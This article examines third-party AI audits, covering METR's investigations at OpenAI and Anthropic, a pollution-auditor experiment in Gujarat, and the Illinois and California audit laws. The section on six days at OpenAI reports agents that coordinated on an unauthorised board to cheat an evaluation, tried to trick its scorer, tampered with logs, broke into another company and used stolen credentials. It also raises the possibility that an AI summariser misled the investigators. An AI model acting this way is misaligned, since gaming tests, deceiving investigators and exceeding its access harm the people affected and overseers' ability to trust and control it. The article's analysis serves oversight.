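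An assurance level describes the audit, not the company, so an AAL-4 audit could show beyond doubt that a developer is careless. Buyers of Common Criteria products often had to learn the same distinction. Common Criteria also let vendors choose the claims to be evaluated, a weakness that Brundage and colleagues try to avoid by letting auditors define their own metrics and criteria. They also want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true, and they want a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

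Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would gain work if developers adopted the proposal. But Brundage and colleagues also recommend restrictions on auditors: disclosure of their financial ties, waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

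A developer that shares non-public information with outsiders usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public. The developer can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Two METR projects in 2026 show how much these terms matter.

### Six days at OpenAI

The earlier project investigated the attack on Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found. About 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes were using an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

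TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, so to read them all, even splitting the work, each would have had to read almost 3,900 messages a day. They gave much of the reading to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided free. Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the result a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

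OpenAI supplied the evidence, the funding and the tool. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it deliberately misled them. They found that one AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent using stolen credentials was acting maliciously and deceptively.

People could reduce this risk by comparing randomly chosen summaries with the original messages. If they checked 300 and found none misleading, the share of misleading summaries overall would probably be below 1%. But a model that gave misleading summaries of only the ten most damaging messages would almost certainly pass this check. The investigators could reduce that risk by having another company's model read the same messages and looking at where the two accounts differ.

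OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack and restricted access even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it kept the investigators from testing what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances.

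The inquiry was still valuable. OpenAI had planned for two days but let the team return for more time. The opening of the full report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The findings also embarrassed OpenAI, so the free credits did not lead to a flattering report. The team's dependence on OpenAI for future access may be more serious, since OpenAI can decide whom to invite after the next incident and which week they may study.

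### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. That comes to about 27 weeks of one person's work, compared with less than four at OpenAI. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

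METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Its main measurement was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence was missing and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

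According to METR, Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would help every competitor, and faster progress is one of the dangers the assessment was about. But a company would have the same right to redact evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell which reason applied.

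The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have good reason to want a second opinion. Another evaluator could provide one by reading the same material under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing any of Anthropic's secrets.

METR was free to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

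Better access did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the line. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. The estimate also includes acceleration from other causes, and METR could only guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

A threshold therefore needs a rule for uncertain measurements. A cautious developer could treat the threshold as crossed unless the whole interval is below two, while a less cautious one could wait until the whole interval is above two. With METR's 1.9 and the same interval, only the cautious developer would have to strengthen its safeguards.

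### Who pays the auditor

Most auditors have a simpler conflict of interest than METR's, because the company they assess pays them and can replace them next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment that tested what happens when a regulator removes that pressure.

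The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
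- Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing convenient numbers.

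Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is unusually good evidence that an audit can change outcomes, because random assignment rules out the possibility that cleaner factories chose stricter auditors.

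The repeated readings may explain much of the effect. If inspectors repeat one reading in five, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much each contributed.

Some of this would transfer to AI. A government could collect a fee from every large developer, pay auditors from the pool and ask a second team to repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would be harder because only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can assess them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors. A regulator that banned one dishonest auditor might lose a large share of the qualified auditors. Developers would also object to an auditor who had just worked inside a competitor.

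The most important difference is that Gujarat already had a legal limit for particulates, 150 milligrams per cubic metre of gas, and an instrument to measure them, so an honest auditor could say that a factory had failed. Even an honest auditor of a frontier developer might find that the filter misses 6% of attacks and have no limit to compare that figure with. The Gujarat reform would make the figure more believable without showing whether it was too high. The factories also knew that the regulator could punish them, so more truthful reports gave them a reason to pollute less.

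### What an Illinois auditor can find

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must have an audit every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors fairly strong access. An auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including complete versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking.

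An auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the results. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick a more agreeable one the following year, which puts pressure on the auditor to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment removed that pressure. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and lawmakers could use that as a model for collecting audit fees centrally.

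The criterion is the weakest part of the audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate.

Suppose a framework says, "Before each release, senior staff review whether our safeguards are adequate." The auditor asks for the minutes of the latest review, which show that testers got past the filter in 30 of 100 attempts and that the senior staff considered this adequate. The developer has done what its framework says. If the staff had never met, the auditor could report a material deviation.

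An auditor could also report a developer whose framework didn't discuss capability thresholds, because the Act requires frameworks to cover them. For safeguards, the developer has to describe how it reviews their adequacy but doesn't have to give a figure. A strict auditor might argue that a developer with no measure of adequacy hasn't really described its review. Another auditor could reasonably disagree, because the Act doesn't state how detailed the description must be.

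The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail. There, an auditor is free to write that 30 successes in 100 is alarming, which could matter to customers and journalists even if the developer has complied with its framework.

An unfavourable audit report carries no penalty by itself. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to follow the framework or have an audit, and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer to skip the audit and pay the penalty.

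Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and explain the redactions as far as they can. State officials can also request the report, but the Act lets developers redact the officials' copy for the same reasons, including to protect trade secrets. If the auditor based a conclusion on the kind of evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, the attorney general might see the conclusion without the evidence. Another clause protects unredacted copies that officials hold from public records requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

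### California's verifiers and its register

California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a system for designating expert auditors as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither law requires AI developers to have an audit.

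The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to publish, by January 2028, its criteria for designating verifiers. An organisation applying to be a verifier submits the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The state therefore judges whether the organisation is competent and independent, while the organisation decides how to test a model.

This means a designated verifier could fail a developer whose own framework has no threshold. For example, a verifier might adopt the 1% limit on misses and report that a filter with a 6% miss rate does not meet it. But the developer can hire a different verifier with a 10% limit, or none. SB 813 requires verifiers to send the state yearly summaries of their standards and methods, but it doesn't require the summaries to include the limits. Including them would help customers notice a lenient verifier.

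An audit could still help a developer who is sued over harm from an AI system, because having had one under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. That gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, and possibly to look for a lenient verifier.

Earlier versions of the bill would have given a verdict more force. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private organisations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell below their requirements. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. This would have made certificates valuable, but also made lenient certifiers more attractive to developers. A later version would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law contains neither the presumption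 nor the commission.

AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors' conduct. The state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell or carry out covered audits. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a check on whether a developer follows its framework under SB 53 would probably count as one.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped this restriction, so an auditor can give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Accounting firms, including those that carry out SOC 2 audits, can follow their own profession's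 independence rules instead.

Auditors must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also report whether the company followed its internal safety rules and describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. Requiring this disclosure is useful, but auditors give the report to the company they audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

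| Law | Who must have an audit? | What does the auditor measure against? | Can the audit fail a developer whose framework sets no threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The Act's list of subjects and the developer's own framework | Only for leaving out a subject or breaking another promise |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Metrics and methods that the verifier proposes | Yes, if the verifier sets a limit, but the developer need not hire that verifier |
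| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register by 2029 | State law, industry standards where they exist, and the company's internal rules | Only if a law or standard supplies the threshold |

### Whether compulsory audits are premature

The phrase "to the extent appropriate standards are available" in AB 1405 points to a serious objection to compulsory audits. If nobody has agreed what a good result looks like, companies may have to pay for verdicts that mean little, and the public may trust those verdicts too much. Data centres caused this kind of confusion when they advertised themselves as certified on the basis of SAS 70 reports whose objectives they had chosen themselves.

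The objection is convincing against audits that judge whether a model is safe. It is weaker against audits that check whether a company kept its promises, because those don't need an industry standard. If a company promises in its framework to run a test every three months and misses one, an auditor can report the failure. These audits may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises, but that risk already exists under SB 53, and more auditors would not remove it.

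Audits could also produce some of the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to learn what works. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. The report argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. In Illinois, auditors will have to describe their methods in the reports that developers publish, subject to redactions. If five auditors measured filters in five ways, a standards committee would at least have their methods to compare.

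### Access that depends on goodwill

Government testers can have the same problem as METR. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. It has competent staff and does not need the developers' money, but it could not have tested any model withheld from it.

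Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help write requirements for private assurance firms, and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. This would give buyers a list of competent testers, but it would not give those testers a right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that UK AISI itself would need legislation to get that right.

The European Union has gone further on access. TNW reports that a panel of 60 independent experts began work under the AI Act in June 2026. A third of them can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a model's developer. The panel can also issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its investigative powers, but only if it finds that a model presents a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The experts will have to decide how much evidence makes a risk concrete.
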